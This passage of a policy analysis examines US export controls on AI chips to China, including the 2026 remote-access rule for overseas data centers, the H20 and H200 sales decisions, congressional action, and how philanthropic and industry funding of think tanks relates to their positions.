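BIS also covered data centers that change customers after acquiring their chips. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local hospitals, loses the contract and rents the chips to a Chinese AI company. The chips never move, but the operator now needs a license for the new use. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the control, because the de minimis rule does not apply.

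Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions." This threat is more serious for operators that plan to expand than for those that already have all the chips they need.

The exemption for recommendation systems lets online retailers and social media companies keep renting chips to choose what their users see. BIS reasoned that these systems are less dangerous than advanced AI models. But the same chips can often run both, so data center operators have to know who their customers are and what they are running.

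*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US companies building data centers in the five countries can import chips without a license if the seller files monthly reports. This exemption gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. The American providers would still need a license to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

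The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights, but kept its worldwide extension of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also made it harder for chip designers in countries that face license requirements to show foundries that their designs are not restricted AI chips. By then, the Commerce Department had already restricted access to some models in another way. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, and the company temporarily withdrew them everywhere (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

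### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,824 TPP per H100 ≈ 758), 2,400 A100s, or 210 B300s. Because BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, a Chinese company will be able to rent fewer chips without triggering the control as chips get faster.

A system of 758 H100s is small compared with those that leading developers use. An Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times that advanced AI typically runs on networks of 100,000 chips or more. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to do the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models. They could still train smaller models or run finished ones for many users.

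BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning facilities that operate as a single system over a network. Otherwise, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of ten buildings and stay below the threshold in all of them. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would work well for running trained models, because separate sites can handle different users' requests. Training one large model this way would be harder, because the sites would have to exchange results constantly and might then count as linked.

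The control also applies only if there is an export or a transfer abroad, so it appears to let Chinese companies rent chips in data centers inside the US, where American authorities can at least inspect the operator.

### What prompted the rule?

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Jensen Huang scandal. The scandal may explain why the rule came out that week, but not why officials were working on it. By late August, the administration was considering a rule on remote access through Singapore and Thailand, and the Commerce Department expected to show it to trade groups as early as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

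The scandal may also have affected the rule's content. The plan reported in August mentioned two countries, and the final rule named five, including Malaysia, where Megaspeed's customers used chips. But journalists may have seen only part of the plan in August. Officials had also been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so their findings could have influenced the rule long before the public heard of the company.

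The best evidence about who got the rule issued comes from inside the administration. CNN reported that the Commerce Department resisted the restrictions for some time, while Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for them. The department also made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which fits this account. A CFR fellow told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." In 2022 the Treasury was the most vocal opponent of strict chip controls, so institutes can't rely on the same department to be sympathetic under every president.

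Pressure from Congress probably helped too. Lawler's bill had passed the House, and Morrison Foerster says people expected intense congressional oversight of how the administration was handling diversion. Officials who issued their own rule could choose the threshold and exemptions before Congress required something stricter.

The argument that institutes influenced the rule rests mostly on the original idea. CSET proposed vetting large cloud customers almost six years before the rule, which requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers. But the problem was obvious to anyone who knew that Chinese companies could rent chips, and Lawler described it in the same terms. No institute is known to have proposed the rule's more distinctive features, such as the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, the treatment of linked data centers or the exemption for recommendation systems.

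The Bureau of Industry and Security also does not credit an institute in its summary of the rule or its opening explanation. It calls the data center control "a logical extension of existing controls," because Chinese companies already needed a license to buy the same chips. It says it is concerned that they could use rented chips to develop AI for weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Researchers may have helped persuade officials of these dangers, but the public evidence suggests that the cabinet dispute and Congress played a much larger role.

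### Reactions to the rule

In the CNN reporting, McGuire called the rule the first "good-faith effort" in 18 months to close loopholes. His approval is unsurprising, since he had worked on the Biden administration's controls and had publicly criticized the gap for subsidiaries, but it suggests that the rule met some of the demands of advocates of stricter controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, said the rule would close loopholes that China had exploited for years.

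Lawyers for companies subject to the rule were more critical. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data center deals "contestable." BIS's reading could expose operators to penalties for renting chips to Chinese companies when they believed it was legal. The firm suggested that clients comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. It also advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

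The rule's effect will depend largely on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which reportedly resisted it. The department's BIS has to find out who is renting chips in other countries, often from operators that would lose business by disclosing this. The rule lets the United States pressure governments that tolerate evasion, with measures including import restrictions and new license requirements. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

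## The decisions to sell H20 and H200 chips to China

The November 2026 rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's chips abroad, but earlier that year the US had begun licensing one of those chips, the H200, for sale in China itself. Researchers at several institutes, including a few who had helped write the original controls, had argued against such sales. The decision is therefore a good test of how much influence they still had.

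### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a license for the H20, the slowed-down chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. But in August, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, and AMD its MI308, if the government got 15 percent of the revenue. The Wire China reported that BIS approved some H20 licenses before officials had formalized the 15 percent deal, which let Nvidia ship some chips without paying.

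Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 within months, apparently to make companies buy domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). In November, Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful B30A, a scaled-down chip from its newest generation, Blackwell.

A month later, on December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP is therefore also about 15,800, more than three times the main limit for China. BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 by moving the chip to case-by-case review.

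The 25 percent charge took the form of an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring them into the US and pay the tariff before sending them to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the chips were routed through the US.

Beijing restricted the H200 too. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that in January, Chinese customs officials said H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, and that the government told tech firms to stop ordering them. By May, the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told some of these companies that they could buy a limited number, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, but should favor Chinese chips for running finished models.

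Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would be 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, roughly what Chinese universities paid for the restricted chips that C4ADS traced. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, which fits this estimate, but also that another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong. At the same price, the stored chips would be worth around $18 billion, so either Nvidia did not count most of them in that quarter's sales to China, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

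On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker graphics card that complies with the controls, at a list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia fills those orders, they could bring in far more money than the H200 has.

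### The case for selling

Supporters argued that the US would have more influence over China's AI industry if it ran on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the US should sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while withholding its best chips. Treasury officials had made a more cautious version of this argument in 2022. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the January rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

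Nvidia said the Biden controls had cost the public billions of dollars in tax revenue and enriched Huawei by removing its strongest competitor in China. In April 2026, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, criticized Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. If Huawei was about to sell chips around the world, a home market protected from Nvidia would help it grow. But Lutnick had told Congress in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. If Lutnick was right, Huawei could sell nearly every chip it made even with Nvidia back in the market.

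The research institute ITIF gave the supporters some backing. In a May 2025 article, ITIF (2025) accepted that the US should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military, but called cutting American firms off from the whole market "a cure worse than the disease." ITIF also argued that foreign sales pay for research, but this argument is weaker for Nvidia than for most companies. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but its sales elsewhere grew even faster, so China's share of the total fell from 21 to 13 percent. CSET's study of military purchases had also found that military buyers are hard to separate from civilian ones.

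ITIF's article came out before the H20 reversal, so it could have influenced the decision, but Nvidia was making much the same case to the president in person. After the H200 decision, Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, offered a different defense in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*. He argued that withholding individual chips mattered less than it once had, and that data centers, power supply and speed of deployment would decide the next phase of competition.

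Beijing's behavior is the biggest problem for the argument about dependence. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from a CSET project that tracks emerging technology, describes a debate in China over whether to buy the best chips available or rely on domestic ones. Officials seem to have chosen a mix of the two. By letting in a limited number of H200s for training, China can use American chips where its own are weakest and still keep most of the market for Huawei.

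### The case against selling

Opponents argued that American chips would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress expected China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1 to 2 percent of US production, and noted that Huawei planned no chip as good as the H200 until late 2027. It also expected Beijing to keep up demand for Huawei's chips through procurement rules, whatever the US sold.

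The institute then estimated how much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 each country would get. The estimate depends partly on whether developers calculate with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300 can do three times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, but the H200 cannot calculate with numbers shorter than 8 bits. With no exports and no smuggling, the US would get 21 times as much new computing power as China if US developers used 8-bit calculations, and 49 times as much if they could use 4-bit ones.

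To estimate the effect of unlimited H200 sales, the institute assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as they would have spent on Blackwell chips. For 8-bit calculations, a dollar spent on H200s buys about 70 percent as much processing power as a dollar spent on B300s. A Chinese lab could therefore match an American training system by paying about 50 percent more. The institute also assumed up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some smuggling of Blackwell chips. In some scenarios, making H200s for China left fewer Blackwell chips for American buyers, because both chips need the same memory, factory capacity and packaging.

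CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* includes a simpler estimate by Chris McGuire. CNAS (2026) calculated the effect of the sales the January rule would allow.

| Source | H200 sales | Estimated effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Unlimited | The US gets 1.2 to 6.7 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 | Beijing lets companies buy as many as they can afford |
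| McGuire, for CFR | 3 million in a year | China adds at least three times as much computing power at home that year | Nvidia earns about the same share of its revenue in China as before the controls |
| CNAS | Almost 900,000 | China gets over twice as many chips as its factories would make in 2026 | Exporters sell all that the rule allows |

The confirmed sales are far smaller, mainly because of Beijing's import limits. The Institute for Progress had pointed out that China had no restrictions on chips like the H200, but customs officials turned the chips away a few weeks later. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, was more cautious in the same CFR article as McGuire, noting early reports that China might reject the offer. Still, by CNAS's figures, 80,000 H200s would equal more than a sixth of a year's Chinese production, so even the sales that went through were a substantial addition.

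The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of chips was what mattered, since a few hundred thousand would have a very different effect from several million. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, objected even to small sales. Kessler had told Congress in July 2026 that only "a small quantity of chips" had gone to China and Hong Kong and that buyers had to accept inspections. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) replied that China's military might use the chips directly, and that Beijing was buying time until it could rely on its own chips. The first concern is plausible, since one Chinese military laboratory had asked for just 16 H100s, but stopping legal sales may do little to prevent such use because a laboratory that needs so few chips can probably get them from smugglers.

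Former officials had made many of these arguments about the H20. In July 2025, 20 national security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, sent Lutnick an open letter calling its sale a "strategic misstep." They argued that the H20 was far from outdated because it ran trained models very well. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the NSC under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the US had given China a way to overcome "their biggest constraint in the AI race." The administration went ahead with the H20 sales and, four months later, approved sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful.

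### Why the opponents lost

Nvidia's lobbyists had achieved little under Biden, but The Wire China reported that Huang bypassed the bureaucracy and made deals directly with Trump. When Trump defended the H20 sales in August 2025, he called the chip "obsolete," and two analysts said his language closely resembled Nvidia's private talking points. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. The two men stayed close, and Catalini and Rugaber report in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that Trump awarded Huang the National Medal of Science in October 2026. Nvidia's influence on these decisions is better documented than any institute's, because there is evidence of Huang's direct access to Trump, his lobbying before the H200 decision, and the similarity between Trump's language and Nvidia's.

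Nvidia also worked to discredit its critics. Five people told The Wire China that Nvidia representatives in private meetings dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling in March 2025, and within an hour Nvidia asked him for a meeting. Hammond said the company's staff told him there was no evidence of diversion.

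Trump was also using export controls to bargain with China over rare earths. In May 2025, after China suspended exports of rare earths and magnets, the US restricted sales of chip design software to Chinese companies. It lifted the restrictions in July, when China agreed to resume some shipments. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, noted that the US had always denied using its controls as economic leverage.

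Bargaining with China explains the H20 decision better than the H200 decision. Trump announced the H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, but Beijing had already banned the H20 and soon limited the H200, so it seems not to have valued the concession much, while Nvidia wanted the sales far more.

By then, the opponents had also lost many of their contacts in government. In April 2025, after meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer, Trump fired David Feith, who led the NSC technology directorate that Tarun Chhabra had run under Biden. The White House later closed the directorate and replaced it with a supply chain security team. In July, the State Department closed an office that had helped coordinate chip and AI policy.

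BIS lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export control policy and license applications, through resignations and cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. Kessler reportedly had limited access to Lutnick, and officials drafted the controls on chip design software without BIS staff. One former official compared the situation to "trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." Institutes could still publish technical estimates, but fewer people in government could check them or argue for them.

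The loss of staff doesn't fully explain the decisions, because Trump refused to sell the B30A in November 2025, after the NSC directorate had closed. The Institute for Progress had published a study warning that B30A sales would sharply reduce the US lead in computing power, but there is no documented link between the study and Trump's refusal. If the institute did influence him, it did not stop him from approving H200 sales a month later.

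Some officials may also have cared less about the evidence institutes had collected on the Chinese military. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the military purpose of the controls was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the controls were really about economic competition. An official who agrees with Ball would have little reason to change position when a researcher finds H100s in a Chinese military tender.

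### Did research shape the conditions?

Several conditions in the January 2026 rule resemble points researchers had made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that American buyers have enough of the chip and that production for China will not divert foundry capacity. The Institute for Progress had raised the same supply problem in its studies of the B30A and the H200.

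But Congress had also been debating a supply condition. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored in 2025 by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included the act in its version of that year's defense bill over Nvidia's opposition, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December. BIS could have taken the condition from the bill, the institute or American companies waiting for chips.

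The rule also limits how many chips a company can sell. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that an exporter's sales of a model to China must stay below half the number it has sold in the US since the model's launch. A cap fits the argument by the Carnegie Endowment and the Institute for Progress that quantity was crucial, but this one is generous. It would allow almost 900,000 chips according to CNAS, and up to one million according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

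The tariff is a simpler explanation for two other conditions. An independent laboratory in the US must test the chips before export, and Covington (2026) notes that chips sent to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Both requirements bring the chips through the US, where the government can collect the tariff.

The performance limit seems to be based on the chips Trump had already approved. Case-by-case review applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to JD Supra. AMD's MI325X, which Trump's offer also covered, performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900. BIS had similarly based its 2022 limit on Nvidia's A100, but to restrict that chip.

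The rule also requires buyers to screen their own customers and includes safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie. The idea was too common by then to credit to CSET's early proposal.

Researchers at three institutes doubted that the conditions would work. CNAS called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable," McGuire called the policy incoherent and unenforceable in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, and IAPS described the policy's enforcement as weak. The conditions rely heavily on what exporters and buyers certify, and BIS has fewer people to check these certifications. If officials did take ideas from the institutes, they used them to make the sales more acceptable, although most of the researchers had wanted to prevent the sales.

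### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Opponents had more success in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, the same month BIS issued its rule. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would give Congress 30 days to review and potentially block any license to sell advanced AI chips to a foreign adversary, much as it can with arms sales. The bill would also ban sales of chips more powerful than the H200.

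Banks got the act into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the White House to remove or weaken the chip provisions, Mills reported in September in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). But according to AIAIAI.FYI, the act stayed in the final text, which Congress was on track to pass in December.

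According to Faisal, the agreed measure would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 under case-by-case review. The bill would therefore make Trump's refusal to sell Blackwell chips law without reversing his decision to sell the H200, which the Institute for Progress and McGuire had warned against.

The administration has not said clearly what it wants to do about the H200. On November 13, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). By then, the government had been licensing the H200 for months. A week later, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*,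 2026).

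## Who funds the institutes

Nvidia has given money both to ITIF, which welcomed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and to CNAS, which criticized the terms for selling the H200. The largest documented gifts for the institutes' work on AI came from Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

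### The grant that launched CSET

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to start CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for the grant, which do not include export controls. The funder wanted officials to have good advice about AI before they had to make big decisions about it. It thought that national security policymakers were "often overly focused on technological superiority," and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely.

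By 2022, former CSET researchers were helping carry out a policy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China, which sounds much like what Open Philanthropy had warned against. This is some evidence that the funder did not dictate their views, although a supporter of the controls could argue that a big US lead makes a race less dangerous.

Open Philanthropy also funded CSET partly because of its first director, Jason Matheny, whom it described as unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million, which brought its three grants to a total of $101.9 million. CSET described the new money as a vote of confidence in its "policy outcomes" as well as its work, so Open Philanthropy was apparently judging the center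 partly by its effect on policy.

CSET has since found other donors. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation have each given between $1 million and $10 million. Nvidia has given less than $15,000, or under 0.02 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave. In its 2023 annual report, CSET said it planned to diversify its funding further and warned that debate about computing power and AI governance could "drift toward groupthink."

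### The same philanthropy's other grants

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and went on to run RAND. Starting in April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND at least $27 million in five gifts for Matheny to spend at his discretion. When it announced the first gift, Open Philanthropy said it was impressed with his work at CSET and in the White House. The largest gift, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, was $10.5 million. Matheny used the money for a research fund, a training program and RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, among other things.

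Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave CNAS about $3.5 million in 2023 and 2024, more than any other grantmaker in the tax filings used in Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*. The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists Open Philanthropy among its funders. Open Philanthropy may also have indirectly funded IAPS, which worked out the landmark-server method for locating chips. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported in 2023 that IAPS was getting its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance.

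CSET, CNAS, IFP and IAPS all support some form of chip control, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their funders were unrelated. Their arguments may still be right, but readers have to judge them on their merits rather than by how many institutes make them.

### Companies and governments

Chip and equipment makers lose sales when BIS tightens its rules, but their interests differ. American equipment makers benefit when allies match US controls, while ASML stands to lose from the MATCH Act. AI companies can gain from the controls because their Chinese competitors need the same chips. Anthropic has supported the controls for years but also gives money to ITIF, which opposes broad controls.

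Governments with interests of their own also fund the institutes. The US government pays for much of RAND's research, and a Pentagon AI office gave CNAS at least $500,000 in the year to September 2025. Japan, where Tokyo Electron is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, each give money to both CNAS and CSIS.

The table uses CNAS's donor lists, ITIF's *Our Supporters*, IFP's *Team* page, and CSIS's *Corporations*, *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* and *Foundation and Nonprofit* lists. Most amounts are the lower ends of the ranges the institutes publish.

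| Institute | Main funders, and others with a stake in chips or AI | Position on controls |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Open Philanthropy ($101.9 million, 2019–2021). Google.org and the Musk Foundation ($1 million each). Nvidia ($2,500) | Early papers favored strict equipment controls but broad chip sales. Later work favors limiting China's access to advanced US chips |
| RAND | US government contracts. Open Philanthropy (at least $27 million since 2023) | Researcher Lennart Heim warned that even a half-speed B300 would greatly exceed the 2023 limits |
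| CNAS | Amazon, Coefficient Giving, Northrop Grumman and a Pentagon office ($500,000 each). Intel, Qualcomm and the Semiconductor Industry Association ($100,000 each). Nvidia ($50,000) | Critical of the H200 policy |
| CSIS | The US, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments, and Qualcomm ($250,000 each). ASML and Samsung ($100,000 each). Nvidia ($50,000). Open Philanthropy ($5,000) | Divided |
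| IFP | Foundations including Sloan, Arnold Ventures and Open Philanthropy (no amounts given). No companies or foreign governments | Against selling China the B30A or H200 |
| ITIF | Nvidia, Intel, TSMC, Samsung, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Anthropic, among many others (over $10,000 each) | Against cutting US firms off from the Chinese market |

### Why matching views prove little

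The institutes with the most money from Open Philanthropy tend to favor controls, and the one with the most chip companies among its donors is the wariest of them. This pattern would appear even if no donor had changed a researcher's mind, because donors look for people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy said it chose Matheny partly because he shared its concerns. Nvidia would have little reason to fund ITIF if ITIF wanted to ban Nvidia's exports.

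Money can influence policy without changing any analyst's opinion. Suppose ten analysts work on chip controls, and five support the controls while five oppose them. A philanthropy gives each supporter enough money to hire four like-minded colleagues. Officials now hear from 25 supporters and five opponents.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet that has investigated Open Philanthropy's network in some detail, doesn't report any case at these institutes of a researcher reversing position soon after a gift or a funder blocking a paper. Either would be much better evidence that money had changed the advice.

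Nvidia has given money to CNAS and CSIS, yet researchers at both have argued for controls that cost Nvidia sales. This is only weak evidence against the idea that donors get the conclusions they want, because the gifts are small. Nvidia gave CNAS less than $100,000 in a year when Coefficient Giving gave it at least $500,000.

### Did one network put its views into government?

The best-documented criticism of the philanthropic money is about hiring. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (*Washington Examiner*, 2026) uses government records to show that Matheny hired his CSET colleague Ben Buchanan for the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The act lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits, which usually keep paying them. Moskovitz, whose money funded most of CSET's work, had become a major investor in Anthropic's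 first funding round in early 2021. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained in 2024 that borrowed staff might be shaping AI policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people." In a letter to Matheny that September, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in Biden's executive order on AI. The letter is about the order, not the chip controls. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

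The dates count against the claim that the chip controls began as a favor to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy launched CSET two years before Moskovitz invested in the company, and Khan and Flynn called for a ban on lithography exports in April 2020, before Anthropic existed. The investment could have given Moskovitz a reason to support controls later, but it can't explain why CSET proposed them.

Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

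The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a more lasting channel of influence. The nonprofit places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and one of Horizon's founders had worked at CSET. One Horizon fellow supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, at BIS, researched whether the controls could reduce risks from combining AI with biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

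Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such placements a conflict of interest because the fellows may work on rules their funders care about. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows by ideology and leaves their work to the offices that host them. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were skeptical of the controls.

These placements are good evidence that philanthropic money brought more people into offices that work on chip policy. It is harder to show that the fellows changed a decision. Senator Jim Banks, for example, had a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, but his office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

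### Industry money and the two CSIS studies

Industry money raises the same worry about research that favors sales. *Allowing Nvidia's H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a statement from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, endorsed the sales the day after Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license them. It came too late to influence that promise, but it defended a decision that Nvidia, an ITIF donor, had wanted. ITIF claims "independence from external direction or bias" in its World Economic Forum profile, *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*. Its donors' conflicting interests make it harder for any one of them to direct its work, but far more of them make or sell chips than compete with Chinese AI labs.

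CSIS published two studies of equipment controls in 2024. Toolmakers paid for Reinsch's, which was critical of unilateral controls, and RAND paid for Allen's, which was more favorable to controls. Each result suited its sponsor, either because the sponsors influenced the authors or because they picked authors whose views they already knew. The studies do show that CSIS doesn't make its scholars agree. CSIS's *Financial Information* also commits it to naming project sponsors on the publication itself, so readers can take the funding into account when they judge each study.

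CNAS claims sole editorial control over its work and takes no institutional positions. It also tells companies that corporate partners get access to its experts and help shape policy conversations. A company could use that access to influence which questions researchers ask, even if it never sees a draft.

### Jobs after government

Tarun Chhabra, who led much of the work on the 2022 controls, now runs national security policy at Anthropic. He told ChinaTalk that the company emphasizes export controls because it expects hardware to be America's advantage for several years. He also said American hardware shouldn't help Chinese data centers "compete with U.S. companies," which is a commercial interest as well as a security one.

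Chhabra argued for chip controls at CSET before he joined the government, so his support for them predates Anthropic's job offer. When an official leaves for a company, the usual concern is that they favored it while still in office. There is no public evidence that Chhabra did, but his current statements about the controls are best read as the view of a company that benefits from them.

Matheny's move to RAND raises a different issue, because RAND is a nonprofit and doesn't compete with Chinese firms. Within a year of his leaving the White House, the philanthropy that had funded his previous institute began funding RAND. Cruz's letter also cites Anthropic's September 2023 announcement that Matheny was a member of the trust that oversees the company. The next month, he told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls," the Examiner reports. BIS had released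 its revised chip rule that month. Matheny was in a position to know, but a chief executive also has reasons to tell staff that their work matters, and he isn't quoted as saying which analyses he meant or what they changed.

Other former officials went to institutes that still argue for export controls. Saif Khan is a fellow at the Institute for Progress, and Chris McGuire went to the Council on Foreign Relations. Both now judge policies they helped write, and that would be true whoever paid their salaries.

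### What donor lists leave out

The Quincy Institute (2025), itself a Washington think tank, scored the 50 leading US think tanks on five yes-or-no questions about disclosure. It rated nine fully transparent and 23 partly transparent, and found that 18 disclosed no donors. Its database tracks money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, so it is less useful for tracing funding from chip companies or philanthropies concerned with AI.

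The institutes most active on chip controls disclose a lot about their funding, but they leave out important amounts. ITIF doesn't reveal whether Nvidia gave $11,000 or $1 million, and IFP gives no amounts for the foundations that fund it. CNAS reports gifts in bands, and its top band would include both a gift of $500,000 and one of $3 million.

The original source of funding can also be hard to trace. CNAS lists at least $250,000 that came from a firm called DALHAP Investments through RAND. Allen's study names RAND as its funder but does not specify whether RAND used money from the government, Open Philanthropy or another source.

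Exact funding amounts and original sources would help readers more if each paper listed them alongside the author's recent government jobs and any investments in the companies affected. CSET already requires its staff to report outside interests to their managers and sometimes adds disclosures to its papers, but it does not publish the full register.

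## Measuring whether the controls work

Officials have given the chip controls several aims, and each needs its own measure because a decision can serve one aim at the expense of another. Selling the H20 to China, for example, earned money for Nvidia but added to China's computing power.

| Aim | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit military use | Restricted chips that military units get, and what they do with them | Public records show requests and purchases but rarely uses |
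| Slow China's chipmaking | The best chips its factories can make, and how many | Factories keep their defect rates secret |
| Limit total computing power | AI chips that Chinese companies own or rent, multiplied by performance | Nobody has a count of smuggled or rented chips |
| Keep a lead in AI models | Months until a Chinese model matches a US one | The answer depends on the test |
| Protect US firms | Revenue, research spending and market share | Sales change for many other reasons |

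Progress on one aim may be weak evidence of progress on the others. A country with the equivalent of millions of H100s can find the 16 that one Chinese military laboratory wanted, even if its AI companies are badly short of chips.

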